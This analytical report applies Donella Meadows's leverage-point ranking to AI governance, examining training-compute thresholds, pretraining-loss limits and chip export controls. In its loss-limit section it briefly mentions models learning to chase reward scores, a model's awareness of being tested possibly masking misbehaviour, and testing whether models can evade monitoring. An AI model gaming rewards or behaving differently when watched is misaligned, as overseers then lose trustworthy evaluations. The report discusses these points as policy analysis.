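# Ranking intervention points in AI governance by their leverage on outcomes

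## Meadows's ranking of places to intervene, and the arguments for it

AI governance is the mix of laws, technical standards, company policies and public pressure through which people steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. People can intervene in it at many points. A legislature can set the model size at which a safety law applies. A trade ministry can stop the sale of advanced chips to another country. A company can write a public purpose into its charter, and a campaigner can try to talk people out of the idea that nations are racing to build the most powerful system. Nobody has the time or money to pursue all of these, so anyone working on the problem needs a way to compare them.

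One way to rank intervention points comes from systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a company, city or ecosystem interact to produce the behaviour of the whole. In this field, a *leverage point* is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in how the whole behaves. Donella Meadows (1941–2001), an American environmental scientist and lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), ranked leverage points by their power. *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System* (1999) puts numbers such as taxes and standards at the bottom, rules and goals well above them, and a society's basic beliefs near the top. If this ranking is right, much of AI policy intervenes where leverage is low, because it consists of numbers and standards.

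Meadows's ranking is not obviously right. Murphy (2022), in *Leverage Is Fractal, Relative… And What Else?*, points out that other writers have cited the ranking thousands of times without formally criticising or validating it. The only evidence for the order is still Meadows's long experience and comments from colleagues.

### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

Meadows explains stocks and flows with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain control the *flows*, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. Money in a bank account and trees in a forest are also stocks, as are intangible things like trust in public officials. The advanced chips in a country's data centres are a stock too, with new deliveries as the inflow and worn-out chips as the outflow. A stock changes slowly because it changes only through its flows, so a full tub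 is still full just after the tap is shut.

Someone running a bath compares the water level with the level they want and adjusts the tap. This is a *balancing loop*, feedback that pushes a system back towards a target (Meadows calls it a negative feedback loop). A thermostat works the same way. Neither the target nor the comparison is visible in the plumbing, so an observer would have to infer the bather's aim from how the bather turns the tap. The same is true of a larger system's *goal*, meaning what the system actually works towards, regardless of its stated mission.

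A *reinforcing loop* (Meadows's positive feedback loop) is feedback in which growth causes more growth. Interest enlarges a bank balance, and the larger balance earns more interest. People with flu infect others, who infect others. A loop's *gain* is how much it multiplies a change each time round. Reinforcing loops drive both growth and collapse. Meadows thought an unchecked one would eventually destroy its system, though a balancing loop usually stops it first, as when an epidemic runs out of people to infect. The reinforcing loop that most worries people in AI is in AI research, where AI systems help to build better AI systems.

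Finally, *delay* is the time between a change in a system and the response to it. Meadows once stayed in an old London hotel where the shower took at least a minute to react to the taps. She turned the tap too far, got scalded, then turned it too far the other way and froze. Balancing loops with long delays overshoot and swing back, even when the person controlling them is sensible. A regulator that needs three years to respond to a technology that changes every six months has the same problem.

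### From a flip chart to twelve places

Meadows first wrote the ranking on impulse, at a meeting in the early 1990s about new rules for world trade, including the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others at the meeting wanted to soften the effects of this huge new system with small adjustments to numbers and weak corrective loops, which she thought "puny". She went to the flip chart and listed nine places to intervene, in increasing order of effectiveness, from constants and taxes up to the mindset that gives rise to the whole system. She had not calculated the order, and by her own account the list was not tightly reasoned. She added, dropped and reordered items as systems analysts and activists sent her their objections.

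One of those changes, the lower ranking of material flows, matters for AI. On the flip chart, Meadows placed them sixth, above both kinds of feedback loop. In the 1997 *Whole Earth* version, reprinted by Nonprofit Quarterly as *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), they were eighth of nine, below both kinds of loop. In the 1999 essay, the structure of material stocks and flows was tenth of twelve, again below both. Restricting the supply of chips would therefore rank above slowing a reinforcing loop on the flip chart but below it in the essay. Meadows made the change after further thought and correspondence, without an experiment.

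The essay also added buffers, delays and the power to transcend paradigms to the original nine places. Here is the full list, weakest place first. Meadows gave no AI examples, so the measures on the right are this report's illustrations. The first measure refers to *training compute*, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

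| Rank | Place to intervene | Group | An AI measure that acts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Constants and other numbers, such as taxes and standards | Parameters | The amount of training compute at which a safety law starts to apply |
| 11 | The size of buffers, relative to the flows through them | Parameters | A reserve of trained testers and computing power for emergencies |
| 10 | The structure of material stocks and flows | Parameters | Export controls on advanced chips |
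| 9 | The length of delays, relative to the speed of change | Feedbacks | A short deadline for reporting serious incidents to a regulator |
| 8 | The strength of balancing loops, relative to what they have to correct | Feedbacks | A regulator's power to stop the release of a model that fails a safety test |
| 7 | The gain of reinforcing loops | Feedbacks | A speed limit on using AI to build better AI |
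| 6 | The structure of information flows (who has access to what) | Design | A duty to publish the results of safety tests |
| 5 | The rules of the system: incentives, punishments, constraints | Design | Fines for frontier developers that break their safety commitments |
| 4 | The power to add to, change or evolve the system's structure | Design | A decision on whether US states may write their own AI laws |
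| 3 | The goals of the system | Intent | A company charter that puts public benefit above profit |
| 2 | The paradigm from which the goals and rules arise | Intent | Persuading officials that AI is not a race between nations |
| 1 | The power to transcend paradigms | Intent | Training officials to plan under several rival pictures of AI |

A buffer is a stock large enough, compared with its flows, to absorb shocks. A lake barely rises in a storm that sends a river over its banks. The fourth place, the power to change structure, is the ability to create new loops and rules, as biological evolution and legislatures do. A *paradigm* is the set of shared and mostly unstated beliefs from which a system's goals and rules arise. Meadows remarks that the ancient Egyptians built pyramids because they believed in an afterlife, and that people today build skyscrapers because they believe downtown space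 is enormously valuable. To transcend paradigms is to recognize that none is the final truth and to choose whichever one serves the purpose. Murphy objects that at the top of the ranking Meadows drifts towards the spiritual and doesn't make clear how to reach the most powerful places. That seems fair, and the AI measure in the last row is strained for the same reason.

The groups in the third column come from *Leverage points for sustainability transformation* (Abson, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), which grouped the twelve items to make them easier to work with. *Parameters* are the mechanical features of a system, which policymakers typically target. *Feedbacks* are the interactions inside the system that drive it from day to day. *Design* covers the institutions and social structures that manage the feedbacks and parameters, and *intent* covers the values, goals and world views that give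 the system its direction. Abson and colleagues call parameters and feedbacks *shallow*, and design and intent *deep*. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* gives an example from conservation, in which the proportion of land under protection is a parameter, a legal right of other species to persist belongs to design, and respecting nature instead of exploiting it belongs to intent. Abson and colleagues argue that most sustainability policy targets levers that are easy to reach but have little power to transform anything.

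### The case for the order

Meadows's broadest argument is that the higher places produce the lower ones. Beliefs about what matters give rise to goals. People write rules to serve those goals, and the rules determine who gets what information, which corrective loops exist and which numbers people set. Changing a goal therefore changes everything below it over time, whereas if only a number changes, people still pursue the old goal by other means. *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs*, a review of research on the United Nations' development goals, describes the same arrangement as a nested hierarchy in which paradigm and intent shape design, design determines feedback, and feedback determines which parameters people can or should adjust.

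Nabavi and Browne (2022) apply the argument to AI in *Five Ps*, a paper on "responsible AI", the movement to make AI systems fair, transparent and accountable. They imagine a social media company whose AI spreads misinformation and extremism. Its engineers adjust the moderation models, and visible moderation improves. But the company still makes its money by maximising engagement, so the models that choose what people see keep rewarding inflammatory posts. Changing the company's purpose from engagement to something such as social cohesion would address the cause.

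This is persuasive up to a point, but the example is invented, and it includes a reason to doubt the argument. Nabavi and Browne remark that a for-profit company is unlikely to support changes that could reduce its revenue. The company will defend its goal precisely because the goal controls the numbers. The fact that goals determine numbers therefore doesn't show whether a reformer with one year and a small staff should work on the goal or on the numbers.

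Influence also runs upwards. Abson and colleagues accept that changing a parameter or a feedback may challenge or even shift people's mindsets, and their example is better public understanding of the effects of climate change. In AI, a reporting rule might bring a string of near-accidents to a regulator's attention, which could change what legislators believe about the technology. Abson and colleagues regard how often and how strongly this happens as a crucial gap in knowledge. The argument from determination requires downward influence to be much stronger than upward influence, but they leave the strength of both to further research.

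Meadows ranks physical structure low, in tenth place, for a more practical reason: it is hard to rebuild. Hungary's road planners sent all traffic from one side of the country to the other through the middle of Budapest, and traffic lights and speed limits can do little about the resulting jams and fumes. She thinks structure matters enormously, but changing it once it is built is rarely quick or simple, so the real leverage was in designing it properly to begin with. Her low ranking therefore applies to finished systems. Structure is a strong place to intervene while a system is still being built and its plans are easier to change, as is the case for much of the physical plant that AI companies use.

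Meadows holds that reducing the gain of a reinforcing loop usually achieves more than strengthening the balancing loops that counteract it. For example, a driver who is going too fast does better to slow down than to ask for more responsive brakes. Slower growth gives the balancing loops, which all have limits and delays, time to work.

A little arithmetic shows when this is true. Suppose that some harm, *S*, grows at a rate *g*, and that a regulator removes some of it at a rate *c*. The regulator works from old information, so it responds to the harm as it stood a time *d* ago:

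change in *S* per year = *g* × *S*(now) − *c* × *S*(*d* years ago)

If there is no delay, lowering *g* by 0.1 and raising *c* by 0.1 reduce harm equally. If the harm doubles during the delay, the regulator sees only half of the present problem, so raising *c* by 0.1 removes a twentieth of today's harm per year, while lowering *g* by 0.1 removes a tenth. If the harm doubles twice, slowing growth is worth four times as much as strengthening the correction. Meadows's claim therefore holds in fast-growing systems with slow regulators, and it weakens as growth slows or regulators speed up.

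The claim leaves out that shortening the delay also helps. In the case where the harm doubled, halving the delay lets the regulator see about 71 per cent of the present problem instead of 50. The equation also doesn't imply that taking a tenth off *g* is as easy as adding a tenth to *c*. If the growth comes from an industry that makes a lot of money by growing, slowing it may take far more political effort than hiring inspectors.

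### Concrete dams and stubborn societies

Meadows's ranking is inconsistent in how it treats that last difficulty, how hard a thing is to change. She says that changing the size of a buffer can be very effective, but puts buffers next to last because they are usually physical, like the capacity of a concrete dam. She says she would have put delays high on the list if they were not so seldom easy to alter; a forest's growth, for example, can't be hurried. These are good reasons, but by the same reasoning paradigms belong at the bottom, since societies resist a change of paradigm more fiercely than any other change.

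Meadows anticipated the objection in her essay and replied that nothing about changing a paradigm is physical, expensive, or even slow. It can happen in a millisecond when a single person suddenly sees things in a new way. She admitted that whole societies are different. For those she borrowed advice from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made the word "paradigm" famous: keep pointing at the failures of the old view, speak with assurance from the new one, put people who hold it in visible and powerful positions, and don't waste time on reactionaries.

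The reply is partly right, because opinions can in principle change overnight, unlike physical obstacles such as dams. But AI policy does not depend on one person's sudden insight. Campaigners want to change a whole society, or several, and Meadows concedes that societies resist such change. At the end of the essay she generalizes that the higher the leverage point, the more the system will resist changing it. If resistance rises as fast as leverage, the ranking loses much of its practical use, because a campaigner cannot tell from the order alone where to intervene.

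Meadows also acknowledged exceptions. In her view, numbers rarely change how a system behaves, but they become leverage points when they move into a range that sets off something higher on the list. Interest rates and birth rates, for example, control the gain of the reinforcing loops through which debt and population grow. She thought such critical numbers were much less common than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay well away from those ranges. Even so, anyone using the list has to find out what a number is connected to before ranking it. She called the order as a whole "slithery", with exceptions to every item that could move it up or down. She offered it as an invitation to think more broadly about change and warned against using it as a scoring table.

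Meadows also warns that people often push leverage points in the wrong direction. Jay Forrester, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who taught her systems analysis, liked to say that people know intuitively where the leverage points are. Time after time he would analyse a company, find its leverage point, and discover that everybody there was already pushing it hard in the wrong direction. A high rank therefore means that a push will have large effects, which may be good or bad.

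### What "leverage" measures

Most of the trouble with paradigms and dams arises because "leverage" has several meanings. It can mean the *total effect* a change would have if somebody made it, or the *effect per unit of effort*, as the image of a lever suggests. It can also mean the *effect weighted by the chance of adoption*, which someone choosing between two bills needs to know.

The literature is inconsistent about whether leverage means the ratio of effect to effort or the total effect. Linnér and Wibeck (2021), in *Drivers of sustainability transformations*, define a leverage point as a part of the system that people can influence "for a proportionally greater effect on the whole", which seems to mean a ratio. Murphy's definition, the place where the least effort yields the greatest reward, is clearly a ratio. Yet *Unlocking and accelerating transformations to the SDGs* describes shallow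 points as easy to change with little result, and deep points as difficult to change with a possibly transformative result. By that description, deep points rank first on total effect, but their ratio of effect to effort is unknown.

Meadows's list combines two rankings, one by total effect and one by the effort a change takes. She ranks paradigms high because so much follows from them, but ranks buffers and delays low because they are hard to change. This mix of criteria is why her treatment of dams fits poorly with her treatment of societies.

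The definition of leverage can reverse a ranking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict international treaty would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and a modest reporting law would cut it by 1 point. The treaty ranks higher by total effect. But if the treaty has a 10 per cent chance of adoption and the law has an 80 per cent chance, the treaty's expected benefit is 5 × 0.10 = 0.5 points and the law's is 1 × 0.80 = 0.8 points, so the law ranks higher. The treaty would need a 16 per cent chance of adoption to match the law.

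But the law may well pass without any help, so a campaigner should also consider how much a given effort changes the odds. Say that one year of work by the same team would raise the treaty's chances from 10 to 13 per cent, or the law's from 80 to 85 per cent. The year on the treaty is then worth 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 points and the year on the law 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 points, so the treaty ranks first again. Each of the three answers is correct for a different question, and people who argue about whether some AI measure is "high-leverage" are often asking different questions.

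The odds also depend on who is intervening. Murphy's example is a system's rules, which may have high leverage in general but which a policymaker can change far more easily than a student activist can. He calls leverage "relative" because a lesser place within the activist's reach may be worth more to them than the best place in the system. He also calls it "fractal" because any place on the list is itself a small system with its own leverage points. A student who cannot change a law may be able to change what one committee member knows about it, and the same approach can be repeated at smaller scales.

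Linnér and Wibeck studied how people around the world explain large social changes, using research papers, government plans, press coverage and focus groups with 136 people in five countries. They advise against speaking of "levers" when the subject is a whole society, because the word suggests a simple machine in which one movement produces the intended result. They are more comfortable with "leverage points", which at least directs attention to the system. "Lever" is still a useful word for something a government, company or campaigner can change, but their caution applies to every estimate of what that change will do.

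### The list in writing about AI

Writers on AI have taken up the list several times, mostly to sort measures into levels. Nabavi and Browne reduce the twelve places to four "leverage zones" (parameter, process, pathway and purpose), which correspond closely to Abson's groups. In their 2022 preprint they maintained that most initiatives in responsible AI were low-order ones: short-term fixes, changes to algorithms and new software tools. They supported this with examples but no count. In *Leverage zones in Responsible AI*, Nabavi and Browne (2023) left the claim out of their abstract and presented the framework as a way to ask better questions. They added that there is a "notable absence" of long-term experiments showing that a policy turns out better, or even different, when its makers take Meadows's leverage points into account. They argued that controlled experiments on whole societies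 are impossible and that the framework is valuable for suggesting hypotheses. They also said that its continued use over two decades shows that people find it helpful. That is weak evidence that the order is correct, since people can find a wrong ranking helpful for a long time if they never test it.

Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, used the same four zones to compare problems with remedies. She drew from the literature four common barriers that stop organisations from acting responsibly with AI: the belief that technology is neutral, staff's lack of power to act, the division of work into modules and supply chains that leaves nobody responsible for the whole, and organisational culture. These barriers operate in all four zones, and Ruster found a mismatch between them and the current practices that should overcome them. This comparison is more useful than sorting alone because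 it identifies gaps, but it does not show how much good filling them would do.

In *From Intelligence to Wisdom*, an article written with help from AI, the blogger s1m0n sorts a long list of AI safety measures into Abson's four groups. Limits on computing power and thresholds in safety tests go under parameters; human feedback in training and the monitoring of deployed models under feedback; laws and international agencies under design; and attempts to replace profit and growth as the aims of AI under intent. The blogger recommends working at several levels at once, but concedes that work on intent is slow, abstract and perhaps intractable.

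These schemes classify some measures differently. Transparency, for example, is an information flow, which Meadows ranks sixth and Abson and colleagues count as design, and therefore deep. Nabavi and Browne also treat it as deep, placing it in their pathway zone with rules and power. But s1m0n puts reporting requirements under feedback, which is shallow. Auditing is lower still in that article, under parameters, on the grounds that it adds a buffer of safety before release. The article also lists limits on computing power as parameters and regulation as design, although such limits usually take effect as clauses in a regulation. If careful readers of the same list can disagree about whether a measure is shallow or deep, calling it "deep" is not by itself much of an argument for it.

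Other authors use the term "leverage point" without adopting Meadows's ranking. *Decoding the Black Box* (2025) names three leverage points for AI governance: openness about data, the involvement of many kinds of people, and routine audits with continuous monitoring. It says these bring significant improvements with little disruption, but gives no measurements. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) is more careful about method. It proposes that regulators stop sorting AI systems into fixed risk categories and instead map who takes part, how decisions pass between technical and institutional layers, where incentives conflict and which feedback loops amplify harm. Regulators would then use the map to identify leverage points. This is closer to Meadows's professional work than a ready-made ranking is. However, *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system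 transformation*, a study that drew such maps for a city's food supply, notes that there is no standard, widely accepted qualitative method for finding leverage points.

People who fund AI safety tend to use "leverage" in its second sense, effect per unit of effort. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviews 34 areas of work and 77 organisations to find neglected, "high-leverage" opportunities, meaning those where the next dollar or worker most reduces risk. One of its main findings is that policy advocacy and communication aimed at getting measures implemented are neglected. In this sense of leverage, changing a paradigm need not rank above changing a parameter. A cheap campaign over a single number could rank first if it were neglected enough and likely enough to succeed.

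*Systems dynamics model for pausing AI*, a 2026 project from AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers do research together, comes closest in this group to calculating effects. It returns to Meadows's original tools, using stocks and flows to simulate how AI capability, public harm and regulation affect one another through feedback loops. A user can change a number and see how the curves change, which no sorting exercise allows. The user also supplies the parameters, so each run shows what follows from that person's assumptions about, for example, how strongly public harm prompts new regulation.

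## Training-compute thresholds: changing a number in the law

A compute threshold sets the amount of training compute above which a developer takes on special legal duties, much as a shop must register for sales tax once its turnover passes a set amount. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. General-purpose models above it count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must meet extra requirements, such as testing the models and reporting serious incidents (Kumar and Manning, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. These thresholds are about as pure an example of a parameter as AI policy has, and Meadows would rank them twelfth and last.

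Legislators care about what a model can do, and compute is only a proxy for that. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by the research group Epoch AI, calls it a useful proxy because models trained with more compute tend to do better on standard tests of AI ability. Compute is also easy to calculate. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations (FLOP) takes about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips for a little over three months. The developer knows these figures before the run starts, when there is no model to test yet.

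### Too many models, and the wrong ones

Companies spend more on training every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning counted roughly 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They expected 165 models above 10^25 (with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

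To get these figures, they projected the world's total compute for AI, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The growth rate matters most, and it is partly a guess. One source implied that compute for AI grows 3.4 times a year and another 6.3 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight to get about 4.1, and they acknowledge that the weighting is subjective. They also warn that the count differs from the number of models the law will reach, because some models will never be offered in Europe and companies that modify someone else's model may acquire duties of their own.

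Epoch AI got similar results by another method. Its median forecast was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure was 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

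A fixed threshold also misses models that it should cover, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The fullest account of the article's figures, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use that number, as the report notes.

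The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the line. But backslashN also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes the training done after a model has learned to predict text, so the company did not get under 10^26 by leaving out that stage. The disclosure also casts some doubt on the forecasts. Anthropic says that outsiders usually overestimate the compute used to train its models. If so, a forecast built on outsiders' estimates would count too many models above each line.

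How fast does a threshold decay? Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, the compute needed for a fixed level of ability after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / 6^*t*

and it falls tenfold when 6^*t* = 10, which gives *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about fifteen months. The whole difference between the American and European thresholds is therefore worth fifteen months of progress.

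The sixfold figure is uncertain. The tenfold fall would take 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and one year if it improved tenfold. There may also be no single rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs a lot but small ones little or not at all. A yearly factor measured on small models therefore may not hold near 10^26, where the law applies. Still, a fixed threshold would not stay useful for long at any plausible rate.

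The two problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that the compute used for frontier models has been growing four to five times a year. After two years, a legislature would have to raise a threshold of 10^26 to about 2 × 10^27 to keep pace with that growth, but lower it to about 3 × 10^24 to keep covering the same abilities. No single number can do both, so a legislature has to decide what it is worried about. It should lower the threshold if the danger is a known ability, such as giving useful help to somebody building a biological weapon, and raise it if the danger is whatever the newest and largest models turn out to be able to do.

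### Limiting loss instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by a different number, *pretraining loss* (Pachocki 2026).

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen:

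loss = −(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* tokens

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. *Perplexity* is e^loss, which in this case is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at every step. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

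Loss avoids the decay just described because it measures a result of training instead of an input. If a better algorithm achieves the same predictions with a tenth of the compute, the loss stays the same. Pachocki also argues that AI's intelligence comes mainly from this training to predict, and that most other techniques only put it to use. Loss can be measured before later, possibly riskier training, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as a benchmark does.

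OpenAI published loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on unseen material from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. The way loss was measured could account for some of that change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this worry and that OpenAI concedes the test set is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve.

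*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the short proposal in full. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One example of such a milestone is a successor to the current practice of monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write out. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing which ones. By 机器之心's figures, OpenAI's unreleased November model was already at 0.732. At the recent rate of decline, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, so a limit in that range would constrain training almost immediately.

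A loss limit also differs from the thresholds in today's laws because a developer that reaches it has to stop, rather than write reports as it must after crossing 10^26 FLOP.

Davidmanheim objects that companies cut text into tokens differently. Two models might predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one company's system cuts the page into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If the other's cuts it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.62, and it looks much closer to the limit. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would count against it. Regulators could probably fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could easily build a shared test set (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

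In an article replying to Pachocki, Kaplan praises loss as a research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not measure what happens after pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and solving science problems, and training rewards its successes. The table uses figures reported by 机器之心 for OpenAI's loss and for Anthropic's internal capability score, which combines many benchmarks.

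| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also highlights the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Mowshowitz extends the point to almost three years of releases, arguing that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from training after pretraining. A limit on loss alone therefore seems hard to defend. However, Pachocki did write "and other measurements", and he himself named progress outside pretraining as a problem.

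The next drawback Kaplan lists is that a developer can make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or train for a goal other than predicting the next token. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the final product need not suffer. A company that wants to lower a general capability score, by contrast, has to sell a worse model or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the cruder example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would catch anything so blatant, but admit that it may be unclear whether some changes in method are cheating.

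The remaining drawback concerns safety. If companies are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or behave worse in other ways. Anthropic compared four recent models on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Scores improved from the smallest model, Haiku 5.5 (3.19), through Sonnet 5.5 (3.10) and Opus 5.5 (2.79) to the largest, Fable 5.2 (2.67). This evidence is thin because it covers only four models, all from one company, and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which could improve its score without improving its behaviour. Stronger pretraining also makes models harder to monitor, as 机器之心 says Kaplan concedes, because they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

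A limit on loss would also leave companies free to keep discovering better algorithms and store them. If the limit were lifted or broken, they could use all of them at once. Larsen and colleagues discuss this at length and support the limit anyway. They think stored progress makes a limit harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the delay did good, and that a flawed standard can be amended once it exists. They would prefer a limit that also covers research on algorithms. They think it plausible that post-training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher.

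According to 机器之心, Kaplan would instead combine several measures. Loss would stay as an early warning. Developers would also track general capability after all training is finished, test internally whether models can evade monitoring, and record how much AI speeds up AI research and how far humans remain involved. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models would check the results. This combination would be harder to game than any one number, but it would be much more expensive and much harder to write into a statute than a count of operations.

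### A cheap first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds accepts nearly all of this. It holds that a threshold only has to select models for a closer look, with almost no effort and before anyone has built them, rather than identify the dangerous ones. Missing a dangerous model is worse than including a harmless one, because the dangerous model gets no scrutiny, while the harmless model's developer only has to do some extra testing and paperwork. That is an argument for setting the line low and using better tests on the models above it. Even the upper end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25, about 300 models by the end of 2028, seems manageable if most of them face only a short initial check.

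Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP alongside tests of company size, which are more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research, according to 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the cutoff could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. He also said that it is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models.

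The worry about small developers is reasonable, but it applies only to a compute test used alone. If a company had to exceed both the compute threshold and one of the financial thresholds, a small developer would be exempt however much compute it used. The factor of 100 fits poorly with Anthropic's disclosures. Most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26, so they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, if at all. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 also gains only the fifteen months calculated above.

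So the number has to keep changing. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can already move its threshold in either direction. They also examine a threshold that adjusts automatically because the law defines it relative to the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of that run would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep the number of covered models stable, but it wouldn't account for developers needing less compute to train capable models. If the largest run is now about 10^27, as Sacks's figure suggests, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it.

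### What the number is connected to

Meadows is right to the extent that a threshold such as 10^26 has no effect on its own. The benefit of a threshold law is roughly the number of risky models it covers multiplied by the good its duties do for each one, so if the duties achieve nothing, no threshold can make the law useful. The same threshold could trigger a form, an inspection or a ban, and the choice between those matters far more than the choice between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26.

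Likewise, even the best duties achieve nothing if every risky model falls below the threshold. A threshold therefore falls under Meadows's exception for numbers that trigger something higher on her list. She thought such numbers were rare, but legislators create them on purpose. They set thresholds where the important models are, so that crossing them matters. A developer just above a threshold then has a strong reason to get below it.

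Because the right threshold changes so quickly, the power to revise it matters more than getting it right at first. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 216 in three years, so a threshold that a legislature revisits every three years will be off by that much before it is revised, compared with a factor of six if an agency can revise it every year. A campaigner who can make one request of a legislature drafting such a law would probably do better to ask for that power than for a lower number. The power to revise the threshold also ranks much higher on Meadows's list than the number itself, in fourth place with the other powers to change a system's structure.

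## Chip export controls: changing the physical supply of computing power

Export controls restrict the supply of chips, whereas a compute threshold leaves developers free to use as many as they can pay for. The United States decides which AI chips its own companies may sell abroad, and it claims the same power over foreign companies whose products depend on American technology. Since October 2022 it has used this power mainly to keep the best chips out of China.

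On Meadows's list, export controls belong in tenth place, with material stocks and flows. She ranked these low because finished structures are hard to rebuild, but that reason hardly applies to AI chips, because most of the world's AI computing power is new. The total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so about 70 per cent of it (1 − 1/3.3) is less than a year old. Whoever controls the supply of new chips therefore controls most of the stock within a year, without taking away existing chips. If a country with 15 per cent of the world's computing power received no new chips while everyone else's computing power grew 3.3-fold, its share would fall to 5 per cent in a year.

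### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for computing power as a point of control. The paper compares computing power with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and finds that computing power has four useful properties.

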